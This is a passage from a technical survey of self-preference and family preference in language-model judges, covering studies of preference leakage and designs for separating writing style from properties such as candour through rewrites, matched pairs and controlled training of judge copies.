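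The amount and type of training also affected the score. Li and colleagues replaced part of the synthetic data with human-written answers or answers from a mixture of other models, leaving 10%, 30%, 50% or 70% from the original generator. The score rose with the generator's share, with no clear threshold below which the effect disappeared. When the students learned from the generator's preferences between pairs of answers instead of its text, the average score fell from 23.6% to 5.2%. When they only had four of the generator's answers in their prompt, without training on them, it was −2.7%. Smaller students produced higher scores than larger ones, perhaps because they mainly learned surface features such as formatting.

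The judges could not reliably identify which answers came from their own students. Shown one answer at a time, GPT-4o was right 41.0% of the time, Gemini 53.2% and Llama 41.8% (guessing would give 50%). Shown pairs of answers, they scored 52.0%, 44.2% and 29.8%. BERT, a much older and smaller language model, distinguished the three students' answers with 82.4% accuracy after training on labelled examples. The students' styles were therefore detectable, and Gemini and GPT-4o favoured their own students' style without being able to identify its source.

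Li and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on pairs of answers that people had already compared. One answer in each pair came from a model they count as GPT-4's student, such as Vicuna or Alpaca. Judged against the human verdicts, GPT-4's rate of wrongly preferring the student's answer was 17.8 percentage points higher than its rate of wrongly preferring the other answer. But no unrelated judge assessed the same pairs, and Vicuna's style might have misled any model.

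How far these results apply to a small judge and its larger sibling depends on why a judge favours its student. GPT-4o had not learned anything from Mistral. It favoured a Mistral model that had learned to write like GPT-4o, perhaps because it prefers writing like its own. A small judge trained on its sibling's answers probably writes more like the sibling as a result, and could favour the sibling's answers for the same reason. But it may have copied only part of the sibling's style, and nobody has measured a leakage score for a student judging its teacher.

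### How much is ordinary error?

Most research on whether judges favour particular models concerns *self-preference*, in which a model favours its own answers. Mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions are useful for studying this because researchers can check which answer is right. Chen and colleagues used such questions in 2025 and, as Awuni and colleagues note, found that some self-preference reflects better answers. Researchers therefore look for cases in which a judge prefers its own answer even though the other answer is better.

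A model that got a question wrong, however, may also be unable to recognise the right answer, whichever model wrote it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) introduced an *evaluator-quality baseline* to allow for this in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* They first measured how often a judge picked its own wrong answer over another model's right one. They then replaced the judge's answer with a different model's wrong answer to the same question and measured how often the judge picked that. They counted only the difference between the two rates as self-preference.

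For example, Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own wrong answers in 62.0% of such comparisons on MMLU, a multiple-choice test. This was 19.3 points above its baseline, the rate at which it preferred other models' wrong answers, so more than two-thirds of the apparent bias was ordinary error. Across 37,448 comparisons, the baseline accounted for an average of 89.6% of measured self-preference. About half of the results remained statistically significant after accounting for the baseline, so this average does not mean that nine in ten judges were unbiased.

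On AlpacaEval, the correction reversed the relationship between bias and the size of the judge. The table gives the results for the Qwen2.5 family.

| Judge | Picks its own worse answer | Excess over picks of other models' worse answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 49.8% | −0.2 points |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 48.7% | −0.4 points |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 41.4% | −2.3 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.6% | 4.9 points |
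| Qwen2.5-14B | 24.9% | 9.2 points |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 22.3% | 11.9 points |

The smallest judges seemed the most biased because they chose almost at random, and so picked the worse answer about half the time. The larger ones made fewer mistakes, but more of those mistakes favoured their own answers. If family preference follows the same pattern, a judge with 1 or 2 billion parameters may be too erratic to show it, but Awuni and colleagues tested no judge smaller than 7 billion.

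After the correction, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 showed a bias against themselves on news summaries, the task that Panickssery and colleagues used to link self-recognition with self-preference. On one set of articles, GPT-4 picked the worse summary in 49.2% of comparisons when it was its own, and 17.8 points more often when it was another model's. GPT-5 ranked the summaries rather than people, so a difference between its criteria and the judges' could have affected this result.

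The baseline measures only whether a judge prefers its own text to other models' text. Roytburg and colleagues tested several sizes of Qwen, Llama and Gemma, so a replacement answer could have come from the judge's sibling. Any preference for the sibling's answer would have counted as ordinary error, so a judge that favoured every model in its family equally could show no self-preference on this test.

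### Verdicts on texts without style

In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (August 2026), Chae, Kim and colleagues tested self-preference on material with no model-written style. Ten models each picked the 20 story elements they considered most useful for a single story from a list of 200 sentences, and did this 30 times. The models then scored all 300 selections from 1 to 7 for qualities such as originality and coherence, without knowing which model had made each one.

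The models' selections differed enough that a simple classifier could identify which model had made one 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Seven of the ten judges gave higher average scores to their own selections, with Kimi K2.6 scoring its own 1.09 points higher. But most of the other judges also scored Kimi's selections highly. After adjusting for the quality of the selections and the strictness of each judge, Chae and colleagues found an average self-preference of 0.003 points, with a 95% confidence interval of −0.05 to 0.06.

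That estimate excludes two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores. With all ten judges included, it was 0.181. Allowing self-preference to vary between judges left the estimate at 0.181 but widened the interval to between −0.08 and 0.44. The result is therefore less conclusive than the first interval suggests, because the average effect could still be moderate and the differences between judges could be large.

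Every selection used the same prewritten sentences, so style cannot have influenced these verdicts. The judges did not reliably favour their own choice of content. This result is consistent with Awuni and colleagues' finding, which came from answers with their vocabulary, formatting and phrasing intact. If style causes family preference, the preference should disappear in an experiment like this one.

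Telling judges who had made a selection did change their scores. Chae and colleagues labelled some selections "your own selection" and others the work of "another language model", sometimes falsely. The first label raised scores by 0.43 points relative to the second, whoever had made the selection. On research proposals, which the models had written in full, it raised overall scores by 0.196 points on a 10-point scale. In both experiments, the researchers had matched the selections or proposals by the judges' own earlier scores, which would already have removed most of any preference that did not depend on the label.

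Whether a judge attributes a text to itself can therefore affect its verdict, separately from the text's style. The effect on a small judge that recognises its sibling's style is unclear. The score might rise if the judge wrongly attributes the sibling's answer to itself, or fall if it correctly attributes the answer to another model. Nobody has tested the effect of labelling an answer as the work of "a larger model from your family".

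### Judges that are harsher on their own family

In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning*, Stahl, Ziegenbein and Wachsmuth (2026) used Gemma 2 27B, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5-72B to compare story feedback written by smaller models, of 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the same three families. They measured family preference much as Awuni and colleagues did, by comparing the win rate a family received from its own judge with the average from the other two. The Gemma judge favoured its own family by 3.80 points and the Llama judge by 2.63, but the Qwen judge gave its family a win rate 2.78 points below the other judges' average.

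Llama's result is weaker evidence of family preference than it looks. The Qwen judge scored Llama's feedback almost as high as the Llama judge did, 2.43 points above the average of the other two judges. Llama's positive figure came mostly from the Gemma judge, which scored Llama's feedback 5.07 points below the average of the other two. Stahl and colleagues do not report confidence intervals, so some of these differences could also be due to chance.

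Qwen's result is harder to explain, because Qwen2.5 had a lift of 7.6 points in Awuni and colleagues' study. Qwen's judge may have responded more strongly to quality than the other judges did in both studies. Its family wrote the best answers in the earlier study, but in this one the Qwen models without additional training gave the weakest feedback in the judges' combined rankings. Greater sensitivity to quality would therefore raise Qwen's result in the earlier study and lower it in this one, even if family membership had the same effect on the judge's verdicts in both. This does not explain Gemma's positive result in both studies.

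Training may also have made the feedback less typical of a model's family, such as Qwen. Stahl and colleagues had trained copies of the small models to give more constructive feedback, using rewards for specific and practical advice.

Cahyono (2026), in *Remembered as Brief*, found that GPT-5.6 Luna was a stricter judge than Qwen3.8 Flash on a more factual task, checking whether other models' advice included critical information such as a warning about carbon monoxide. In answers from GPT-6 Luna, the GPT judge found 62% of the required items and the Qwen judge found 82%. This 20-point gap was the largest, but the GPT judge was also stricter with the other four models, by 12 to 18 points. With only two judges, the comparison cannot show whether GPT-5.6 Luna was too strict with its relative or Qwen3.8 Flash was unusually lenient with it.

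Spiliopoulou and colleagues report that Llama 3 8B also gave its own answers lower scores than the human ratings of those answers predicted. This is the opposite of self-preference, and it does not show how the model would score answers from Llama 3 70B.

### How the results could fit together

These results are compatible if family preference depends on style, the task and the judge's skill. The clearest positive effects come from open-ended answers, where a model can use its own phrasing and layout. Li and colleagues found the least preference leakage on mathematics and more on writing and programming. Checking for a carbon monoxide warning is more like mathematics, and choosing from prewritten sentences leaves no room for style. Candour is a matter of judgement and depends partly on phrasing, so it is probably among the properties more vulnerable to family preference.

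The lift also depends on which judges are used for comparison. Comparing a judge with judges from other families cancels out any preferences they all share. If they all overrate long answers with headings, and the large model writes such answers, the lift will be zero even though every verdict is wrong. If one comparison judge underrates a family's style, as the Gemma judge may have done with Llama's, the lift will be positive even if the family's own judge is fair. A lift of 6.7 points therefore measures a difference between judges, and the error in any one judge's verdicts could be larger or smaller.

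None of these studies controlled what the judges had trained on, so it is unknown how much of that lift comes from exposure. In Awuni and colleagues' higher-precision run with small judges, the distilled Gemma 2 9B favoured its family by 11.5 points, compared with 8.3 for Yi, 3.7 for Qwen and 3.1 for Llama. Exposure could explain Gemma's lead, but Gemma also had the largest lift among the bigger judges, where its judge was the undistilled 27B version, so something else about the family may be responsible.

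## Can changing the texts remove the confound?

Researchers rarely control a judge's training, but they can edit the texts it reads. If they can change an answer's style without changing its candour, they can measure how much each affects the verdict. This could keep them from treating a judge's preference for a style as evidence of candour. It would not show why the judge has that preference, since exposure, shared training and visible cues could all produce it.

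### A two-by-two set of texts

In the candour example, the researcher can separate style from candour by preparing four versions of each answer. The candid versions state the unwelcome facts and doubts that the evasive ones leave out. The table gives invented scores out of 10 from a small judge.

| | Candid | Evasive |
|---|---|---|
| Larger sibling's style | 8.0 | 7.0 |
| Rival's style | 6.5 | 5.5 |

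The effect of candour is the average difference within the rows, and the effect of style is the average difference within the columns:

candour effect = ½ [(8.0 − 7.0) + (6.5 − 5.5)] = 1.0

style effect = ½ [(8.0 − 6.5) + (7.0 − 5.5)] = 1.5

This judge responds to candour, but it responds more to style. It even scores an evasive answer in its sibling's style above a candid answer in the rival's. The effect of candour within each style matters as well as the average effect. If the evasive answer in the sibling's style scored 7.8, candour would add 1.0 point in the rival's style but only 0.2 in the sibling's, so the judge would barely penalise evasion in its sibling's style.

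The researcher can show a pairwise judge two equally candid answers, one in each style, and count how often it picks the one in the sibling's style. That rate is the baseline that the 80% result lacked. If it is 75%, the judge's picks are still weak evidence of candour. If it is 55%, 100 independent pairs split 80 to 20 give a combined likelihood ratio of more than 900,000. This assumes that the prepared answers affect the judge in the same way as the originals.

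### Making the four versions

A model's style is most reliably captured by having that model write the text. The large model can answer each question twice, once told to disclose everything awkward and once told to leave it out. The rival can then put both answers into its own words, so that both styles cover the same points. Having one model imitate another is riskier, because the actual writer's style mostly showed through in the cross-imitation experiment described earlier.

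This procedure has a flaw, because only the rival's versions are rewrites. Rewriting can correct errors or smooth the prose, and the judge may respond to that instead of the rival's style. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, offer a solution, which they developed for reward models. A language model rewrites a response to remove an attribute, then rewrites the result to restore it. The researchers compare the two rewrites and ignore the original. For responses that start with the attribute, the estimate is the average of

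R(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(Re(y, 0)),

where R is the score, y is the original response, and Re(y, 0) and Re(y, 1) are rewrites without and with the attribute.

They tested the method on whether a film review starts with a vowel, which should not affect its score. They added typos only to reviews that started with a vowel, and GPT-4o corrected the typos as it rewrote, without being asked. One review scored −7.6 originally and −5.6 after both the first and second rewrites. Comparing the original with the first rewrite would suggest that starting with a vowel lowers the score by two points, while comparing the two rewrites correctly gives zero. Across the whole collection, the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero however many typos they added.

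The side effects of rewriting cancel if they are the same whether the rewrite adds or removes the attribute, and if their effect on the score simply adds to that of the attribute. Rewrites for candour may not meet the first condition. Adding an admission of doubt usually makes an answer longer and removing one makes it shorter, so a judge that gives longer answers higher scores would seem to reward candour. Replacing each removed admission with neutral text of the same length would reduce this problem.

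The closest published set of texts comes from Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Style Wins, Substance Loses*. They used DeepSeek-V3 to rewrite 600 research ideas from conference papers, giving 15 versions of each idea. Some versions change only the presentation, for example by making it grander or more confident. Others remove the substance, add a logical flaw or add useful detail, and some combine weak substance with persuasive language. Four general-purpose judges scored a plain, sound idea above a persuasive, weak version of it in only 55% of comparisons, with ties counted as failures. But the experiment did not test family preference, because its styles are ways of promoting an idea rather than the habits of particular models.

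One of their results shows why a small style effect is not enough. In one condition, style changed the scores of OpenReviewer, a model trained to review papers, by only 0.078 points on average. The effect was small because OpenReviewer gave nearly everything the same score, and in that condition it never scored the stronger version of an idea above the weaker one.

### Checking candour and style separately

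If the small judge checks whether the rewritten answers are still candid, its preference for a style can bias the result. A safer method is to list the unwelcome facts for each question before anyone writes an answer. People who do not know the source of each version can then mark which facts it states.

Even careful rewriting changes some content, so people need to check the results. Annotators who compared Ji and colleagues' originals with versions meant to differ only in style judged that about 93% kept the substance and about 90% kept the same quality. For the most exaggerated style, 87.5% kept the substance and 82.5% kept the quality. A researcher can discard the rewrites that fail, but will probably have to discard more as the change in style gets larger.

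A classifier unrelated to the judge can check whether the style changed, but it needs the right training. In *Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing*, Armstrong (2026) trained one to tell which of seven models had written a passage about financial risk. It was right 98.7% of the time on the original passages, 53.1% after another model had paraphrased them, and 29.0% after a rewrite in the style of company filings, compared with about 14% for guessing. Rewriting seemed to have removed most of the models' styles.

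However, a classifier that also trained on rewritten passages identified the source 99.3% to 99.8% of the time, so the rewriting had changed the clues without removing them. When Armstrong left the company-filing style out of the training data but kept three other kinds of rewriting, the classifier was still 83.4% accurate on that style. Testing only with a classifier trained on originals can therefore greatly overstate how well rewriting hides the source.

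In the two-by-two design, the classifier should learn from candid and evasive examples of both styles, so that it cannot use candour as a clue to the source. It should then recognise the intended style equally well in candid and evasive answers. Whether or not it succeeds, the small judge may use different clues, including ones the classifier misses.

### What simpler controls leave in place

Hiding the authors' names prevents the label effects described in the previous section, but doesn't change the style of the texts. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models ranked medical answers without seeing who had written them. Judges ranked their own family's two answers 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did. Since one of the two could be the judge's own answer, the figure combines self-preference with family preference.

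Other common controls alter the text but leave much of the style. The next table shows how often classifiers identified the source of altered texts in two studies. The results for the small chat models come from *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, and those for the eight families come from Modarres and colleagues.

| Change to the texts | Four small chat models | Eight model families |
|---|---|---|
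| None | 96.3% | 81.4% |
| At most 100 words, in one paragraph | 93.0% | – |
| Plain text without formatting | 91.4% | – |
| No opening or closing words, formatting, capitals or punctuation | – | 67.0% |
| Paraphrase by another model | 92.2% | 71.9% |
| Paraphrase, then the removals above | – | 55.9% |
| Summary by another model | 57.5% | – |
| Guessing | 25.0% | 12.5% |

Matching length and stripping formatting hardly affected the first classifier. These controls still help if a judge simply favours long answers or bullet points, but family preference seems to involve more than that. When Awuni and colleagues adjusted their regression for length, estimated quality, answer similarity and several other factors, the coefficient for sharing a family rose from 0.270 to 0.301. Their similarity measure captured broad meaning and style, so it could have missed specific habits such as lists or hedging.

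Having a third model rewrite every answer is a stronger control. It still keeps the original author's choice of points and examples, and it adds the third model's wording, as the "caveman" rewrite did. The third model should not belong to the judge's family, because its wording would then make every answer more familiar to the judge. Rewriting might also remove an expression of doubt, and so remove the candour that the researcher wants to measure. Summaries removed the most style in the table, but they are also the most likely to drop an awkward detail.

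### Changing a few words, then the whole style

In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, Mahbub and Feng (2026) tested whether disguising an answer reduces self-preference. Five models, from Qwen2.5-7B to DeepSeek-V3, answered multiple-choice questions about long passages and explained their choices. Each then judged its own answers against those of the other models. The researchers focused on pairs in which the judge's own answer was wrong and the other was right, and counted a verdict only if it stayed the same when the two answers were shown in reverse order.

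The researchers first had a separate model replace two words in the judge's own answer with synonyms. Judges then chose the right answer more often. Among four further models, the gains ranged from 3.2 to 6.7 percentage points, with Mistral Small 24B rising from 26.8% to 33.5%. Judges that had written neither answer reacted much less to the same edits, and human raters found no difference in quality across 500 examples, which suggests that the gains did not come from making the answers worse.

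Mahbub and Feng attribute the improvement to weaker self-recognition. But in those four models, correct recognition fell by only 1.1 to 3.3 points. Mistral, which improved most as a judge, had recognised 8.3% of its own answers before the edits. The synonyms may have made an answer less familiar with little effect on whether the judge could identify its author.

To remove the difference in style altogether, Mahbub and Feng next had each judge paraphrase its rival's answer, so that both answers were in the judge's own style. They expected self-preference to fall further, but the judges recognised their own answers more often and chose their own wrong answers more often. Mahbub and Feng attribute this to *shared belief*: once style no longer separates the answers, a judge picks the one it agrees with, which is usually its own.

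One experiment swapped the explanations to separate the effect of belief from that of style. The judge saw its own option with an explanation written by the rival, and the rival's option with an explanation written by the judge. The three stronger judges became more likely to pick the rival's option, which suggests that their own style could outweigh their earlier choice. The two weaker judges did not show this effect. A stronger model may also write more convincing explanations, so the swap does not isolate style completely.

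The paraphrasing experiment also does not show that rewriting by a neutral model would fail. The judge did the paraphrasing, and it changed only the rival's answer, which could have lost detail. Even so, a simple preference for familiar wording cannot explain the result, because the paraphrase should have made the rival's answer more familiar to the judge and therefore more attractive.

A small judge and its larger sibling may also share mistaken beliefs learned from the same data. If both wrongly treat a drug as harmless, the judge may rate its sibling's reassurance as candid and the rival's warning as misleading. Rewriting the two answers in a common style would not help. The two-by-two set avoids this problem by presenting the same claims in both styles.

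Some of the apparent self-preference in this experiment may have been ordinary error. Roytburg and colleagues reran the setup with their baseline, the rate at which a judge picks other models' wrong answers. Qwen2.5-7B picked its own wrong answers in 30.0% of cases, 6.5 points below its baseline, and Llama 3.1 8B did so in 33.5%, 7.6 points below its baseline. Only Llama 4 Scout, the largest of the three, still favoured itself, by 6.5 points. A researcher should therefore measure this baseline before disguising texts, especially with a small judge, because there may be no preference to remove.

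### Pairs of equal quality

Researchers can also look for answers that already match in quality, which avoids rewriting. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, collected answers from 20 models to 100 tasks. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored every answer from 0 to 10, and the researchers treated two answers as equal if their average scores differed by no more than 0.25. Each of the 20 models then judged equal pairs that included its own answer. The bias of model i is

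β_i = ρ_i − ρ_i^null,

where ρ_i is the share of these pairs in which the model picks its own answer in both display orders. The baseline, ρ_i^null, comes from equal pairs by other models. The researchers designate one answer in each pair as the target, and count how often the judge picks it in both orders.

LongCat-Flash-Chat picked its own answer in 74.1% of pairs, against a baseline of 43.4%, for a bias of 30.7 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked its own in 19.3%, against 42.2%, for a bias of −22.9 points.

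These pairs resemble a single column of the two-by-two table, in which the measured property stays the same and the style differs. They have the advantage of using natural texts. But the baseline does not remove the effect of style, although Yang and colleagues intend it to. Their definition counts every pair of answers by other models twice, with each answer as the target once. The baseline is therefore always half the rate at which the judge sticks to one answer, whatever its preferences. A judge that always picks the longer answer and always writes the longest one would have ρ = 1, a baseline of 0.5 and a bias of 0.5, even if it preferred its own answers only for their length.

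The equality is also approximate. The two models' scores for the same answer differed by 0.54 points on average, more than twice the gap allowed between two "equal" answers. In a check on deliberately difficult cases, the automatic method agreed with human groupings on 79.8% of pairs.

Answers matched on overall quality can also differ in candour, because a candid but disorganised answer can get the same total score as an evasive but polished one. If the scoring models reward polish, a plain answer needs better content to reach the same score. A judge that ignored polish would then be right to prefer the plain answer, but it would look biased towards the model that wrote it. In the candour example, the researcher should match answers on the unwelcome facts they state instead of on a general score.

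### When the property is partly a matter of style

A writer can admit the same doubt in many styles, so a rewrite can change the style and keep the candour. Warmth is harder to separate from style because it is partly a matter of wording, such as a friendly greeting or a reassuring phrase. If the large model writes warmly and its rival writes tersely, rewriting the large model's answer in the rival's style also removes the warmth. A warm version in the rival's style may then be impossible to write, or so unlike the rival's writing that a classifier would not recognise it. Reber and colleagues' method cannot fix this, because it requires a rewrite that changes one attribute and leaves the others roughly as they were.

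Judging creativity presents the same difficulty. Modarres and colleagues' classifier identified the source of 87.8% of creative texts on prompts unlike those in its training data, so such texts clearly have recognisable styles. But the unusual images and rhythms that reveal the author may also make a story creative. Replacing the story with a plain summary would hide the author better but leave little creativity to judge.

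For properties like these, style can affect the verdict without causing an error. In Ji and colleagues' experiment, changes in presentation moved clarity scores by 1.185 points on average, compared with 0.566 across all five qualities the judges scored. Some of the effect on clarity may be correct, because a wordy version of an idea can be less clear than a plain one.

The researcher can still change features that identify the author but do not affect the property being judged. A researcher studying warmth might keep the greetings and reassurance but replace the transitions, layout and closing phrase typical of the large model. Suppose human readers find the edited answers just as warm, but the small judge picks them 70% of the time instead of 80%. Then 10 points of its preference came from something other than warmth as people perceive it. The remaining 20 points above an even split could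 reflect warmth or features of the style that the edits missed.

It also helps to test the judge on warm and cold texts by human writers with no connection to either model. If the judge reliably picks the warm ones, it can detect warmth in an unfamiliar style, though it may still rely on familiar phrasing when it reads its sibling's texts.

If every edit that weakens the sibling's style also lowers the human ratings of warmth, changing the texts cannot separate style from warmth. The researcher can then report that the judge prefers the sibling's style and that people find it warm, but not that the judge prefers it because it is warm.

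## Can changing the judge remove the confound?

Rewriting the texts can show how much a verdict depends on style, but not why the judge responds to that style. To test whether exposure is the reason, researchers have to compare judges that differ in exposure and in as little else as possible. The most reliable way to get such judges is to train them. Existing judges are easier to use, but they differ from the small judge in several ways at once, including how well they judge.

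### Training two copies of one model

The researcher trains two copies of one open small model on the same prompts, using the larger sibling's answers for one copy and answers by people or a different model for the other, which is the control. Both copies then judge the same pairs of answers from the candour example. Neither copy's training data included these pairs. The copies share their architecture, pre-training and family, so none of these can explain a difference between their verdicts.

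The size of that difference depends on who wrote the control answers. Suppose an untrained copy picks the sibling in 65% of pairs, a copy trained on the sibling's answers does so in 72%, and a copy trained on the rival's answers does so in 58%. The two trained copies differ by 14 points, but 7 of those points come from training on the rival's answers. If humans wrote the control answers, the gap can include the effect of learning to write like any chatbot. Using a third model's answers avoids both problems but adds that model's style, so it is worth keeping an untrained copy and using more than one control.

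Even with the same prompts, the two copies can receive unequal training. If the sibling's answers average 400 tokens and the human ones 200, the exposed copy learns from twice as much text. The researcher can choose answers of similar length, then give both copies the same number of training steps at the same learning rate. Stopping each copy when it seems to perform best could make their training unequal again.

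The quality of the training answers is harder to match, and better answers may produce a better judge. Chaganti (2026), in *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities*, trained copies of Qwen3-0.6B to summarise and label news articles. Some copies learned from an 8B reasoning model and others from Llama 3.1 8B, with the same 401 articles, training recipe and three random seeds. The copies that learned from the reasoning model closed 58% of the gap in summary quality between the original model and the reasoning model. The copies that learned from Llama wrote summaries no better than the original model's.

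These students wrote texts rather than judging them, but two copies of a judge could diverge in the same way. If training on the sibling's answers made one copy better at noticing candour, it might pick a candid sibling more often for that reason alone. To reduce this risk, the researcher can match the two sets of training answers on human ratings of quality and use prompts unrelated to candour, such as requests for recipes. Both copies should then judge pairs of candid and evasive answers written by people. If they are equally accurate, a difference in skill is less likely to explain their different verdicts on the sibling.

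Chaganti also trained a student through a commercial service that used a larger teacher and added synthetic examples. Because the teacher and the amount of data changed together, that student's results cannot be attributed to either one alone. Chaganti also found that changing only the random seed could considerably change a student's more subjective labels. An experiment on judges therefore needs several copies of the judge for each condition, or the researcher may mistake random variation in training for an effect of exposure.

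The starting model matters too. Qwen3-0.6B would be a poor choice because Alibaba distilled it from larger Qwen3 models. OLMo models are more suitable because their developer publishes the training data and versions of each model from several stages of training. The researcher can start from a version that has had no chat training and use a larger OLMo model as the sibling. OLMo 3's pre-training text often mentions ChatGPT, so it probably contains some of ChatGPT's answers, but the researcher can search the data for chatbot output.

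### Varying the dose

Comparing two copies tests only one level of exposure. With more copies, the researcher can keep the total number of training answers fixed and vary the share written by the sibling, for example 0%, 1%, 10%, 50% and 100%. If exposure drives the verdicts, the rate at which a copy picks the sibling should rise with that share. Preference leakage rose this way in Li and colleagues' experiment, although they varied the training data of the models being judged rather than the judge's.

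Even small doses may matter. Rawat and colleagues could identify a student's teacher after only 32 training examples, which would be 0.3% of a set of 10,000 answers. However, their method compared the student's probabilities before and after training, and it may take a much larger dose to change a judge's verdicts.

A rising curve is not conclusive, because if the sibling's answers are better than the ones they replace, the quality of the training data also rises with the dose. Training a second series of copies on increasing shares of the rival's answers can help separate the effect of exposure from that of quality. Exposure should make these copies favour the rival more. If the copies in both series increasingly favour the sibling instead, they are probably getting better at judging a real difference between the two models' answers.

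The experiment measures the effect of adding exposure to a particular model. It does not measure how much of a released judge's 80% comes from exposure, because the judge's developer may have trained it on millions of answers, or on token probabilities instead of text. If the sibling's advantage levels off at 10 points well before the highest dose, though, more text of the same kind would probably add little.

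### The nearest published experiment

In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured two judges' self-preference before and after changing what they had trained on. (This is a different team from the Chen and colleagues who studied self-preference on questions with checkable answers.) Chen and Wang's team fine-tuned the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B on UltraChat-200k, a set of ChatGPT-generated dialogues, using the same training settings for both. Each model answered 500 AlpacaEval prompts, then judged its own answers against the other model's, with each pair shown in both orders.

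Their measure, the *DBG score*, is the win rate a judge gives its own answers minus the win rate a panel of "gold" judges (GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3) gives them. As a check, people also compared 100 pairs of answers from Llama 3.1 70B and 8B. People gave the 70B model a 63% win rate and the panel gave it 66%, but the two agreed on only 74 of the 100 pairs. With those win rates, they would have agreed on about 54 by chance.

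Fortunately, the panel matters less when the two models' scores are added. Let w_L be the win rate that the Llama judge gives Llama's answers, w_Q the win rate that the Qwen judge gives Qwen's answers, and g the panel's win rate for Llama. The sum is

(w_L − g) + [w_Q − (1 − g)] = w_L − (1 − w_Q).

The panel's g cancels, leaving the difference between how often the Llama judge and the Qwen judge pick Llama's answers. The table gives the scores and this difference in percentage points.

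| Versions of the two models | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gap between the two judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base versions | 10.5 | 2.1 | 12.6 |
| Both fine-tuned on UltraChat | 2.1 | 1.1 | 3.2 |
| Developers' own chat versions | 6.1 | 7.6 | 13.7 |

The paper's text attributes the first pair of scores to the chat versions, apparently by mistake, because it also presents them as the scores before fine-tuning. With 500 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 2 points, so neither UltraChat score is clearly above zero. The gap's fall from 12.6 to 3.2 is harder to attribute to chance.

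Post-training data therefore seems to affect how much two judges disagree about each other's answers. But the fine-tuning changed the answers as well as the judges. In the experiment described earlier, a classifier could barely tell Llama from Gemma after both had trained on the same ChatGPT dialogues, so the judges here may also have had less style to react to. Another result from Chen and colleagues supports this. When DeepSeek-V3 rewrote the answers of the Llama 3.1 70B and 8B base models in one "attractive" style, the 8B model's score fell from 18.7% to 7.2% with the same judge.

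The experiment also provides little evidence about how training on a model's output affects a judge's verdicts on that model, which is the concern with a small judge and its larger sibling. ChatGPT wrote the training dialogues, but the two judges did not assess ChatGPT's answers. A simple extension would have the base and UltraChat versions of each model judge the same set of answers, half by ChatGPT and half by a rival. Any change in verdicts would then come from the judges alone.

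### Judges that already exist

A researcher who cannot train models can compare the small judge with another judge, but a difference in ability can look like a difference in exposure. Suppose the second judge would give exactly the same verdicts as the small one, except that it guesses on half of the pairs. It would then pick the sibling in

0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 50% = 65%

of pairs. The gap of 15 points would look like the effect of exposure, although the second judge merely guesses more.

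Guessing can also look like bias. When Chen and colleagues paired Qwen2.5 chat models with Llama 3.1 70B, the 0.5B model had a DBG score of 41.7% and the 14B model 2.1%. They suggest that larger models judge more fairly. But a judge choosing at random would also score 41.7% if the gold panel gave the 0.5B model's answers a win rate of 8.3%, which is plausible against a 70B model. As in Roytburg and colleagues' study, much of the smallest judge's apparent bias may be ordinary error.

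The researcher can check for guessing by having both judges assess pairs of answers from two models unrelated to either judge. A judge that often guesses will be closer to 50% on those pairs too, whereas one that merely lacks exposure to the sibling should differ from the small judge only when the sibling's answers are involved.

**An older small model.** A model finished before the larger sibling existed cannot have trained on the sibling's text. If an older model from the same family also picks the sibling in 80% of pairs, exposure to that particular sibling is not necessary for the result. Release dates do not establish which model came first, because a developer can use an unreleased model as a teacher, as Meta did with Behemoth. An older judge may also have trained on text from the sibling's predecessors. Classifiers that Ko and colleagues trained on an early version of a model family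 recognised most text from later versions, so exposure to a predecessor could have much the same effect. Older models are also usually weaker, which makes a lower rate hard to interpret.

**The small model's base version.** Comparing a judge with its own base version holds pre-training constant and removes what the judge learned in post-training. This helps if the small model was trained on its sibling's answers during fine-tuning, as Qwen3's small models were. It does not help with Llama 3.2 3B, which learned from larger models' token probabilities in pre-training. Base models are also less able to follow instructions, so Chen and colleagues had to put two worked examples in the prompt before theirs would judge. Nor is a base model necessarily a more neutral judge. In one comparison, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B had a DBG score of 25.6%, while the chat version had only 0.2%.

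Human raters share no weights, training recipe or training data with the large model. If people who don't know the sources pick its answers in 60% of pairs and the small judge does so in 80%, the extra 20 points come from some difference between the judge and the people, which may be exposure, shared training or a different idea of candour. People can also recognise a chatbot they use every day, so the researcher should ask them afterwards which model they think wrote each answer. They also differ from the judge in ability. A rater may miss an omitted drug interaction that a model would notice, or be less willing to read 200 long answers with equal care.

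The main advantage of a simple statistical classifier is that the researcher knows everything it was trained on. It can learn to score candour from human-written answers labelled candid or evasive, without training on any model's text. But it may learn only crude cues, such as the word "however", and would then miss candour expressed in other ways. The researcher would need to test it on labelled answers in several styles before comparing it with the small judge. A classifier that starts from a pre-trained language model loses the main advantage, because that model may have been trained on the sibling's output.

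A classifier can also test whether recognition requires exposure to the larger sibling's text. Researchers could train it to distinguish the family's smaller models from the rival, using none of the sibling's text, and then test it on the sibling's answers. If it assigned them to the right family, that would show that the family's style is enough to identify them, although the small judge might use different evidence.

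### Judges from other families may be exposed too

Using a judge from another developer rules out shared weights and removes much of what sibling models have in common. If that judge also favours the large model, the large model's answers may really be candid, or they may contain a cue that any capable judge would detect. However, the new judge may also have trained on the large model's text.

Models from different companies can have overlapping training data because of the web, public datasets and distillation across companies. Any model trained on UltraChat, for example, has learned from ChatGPT, whichever company released the model. Some developers describe distillation openly, and others dispute it.

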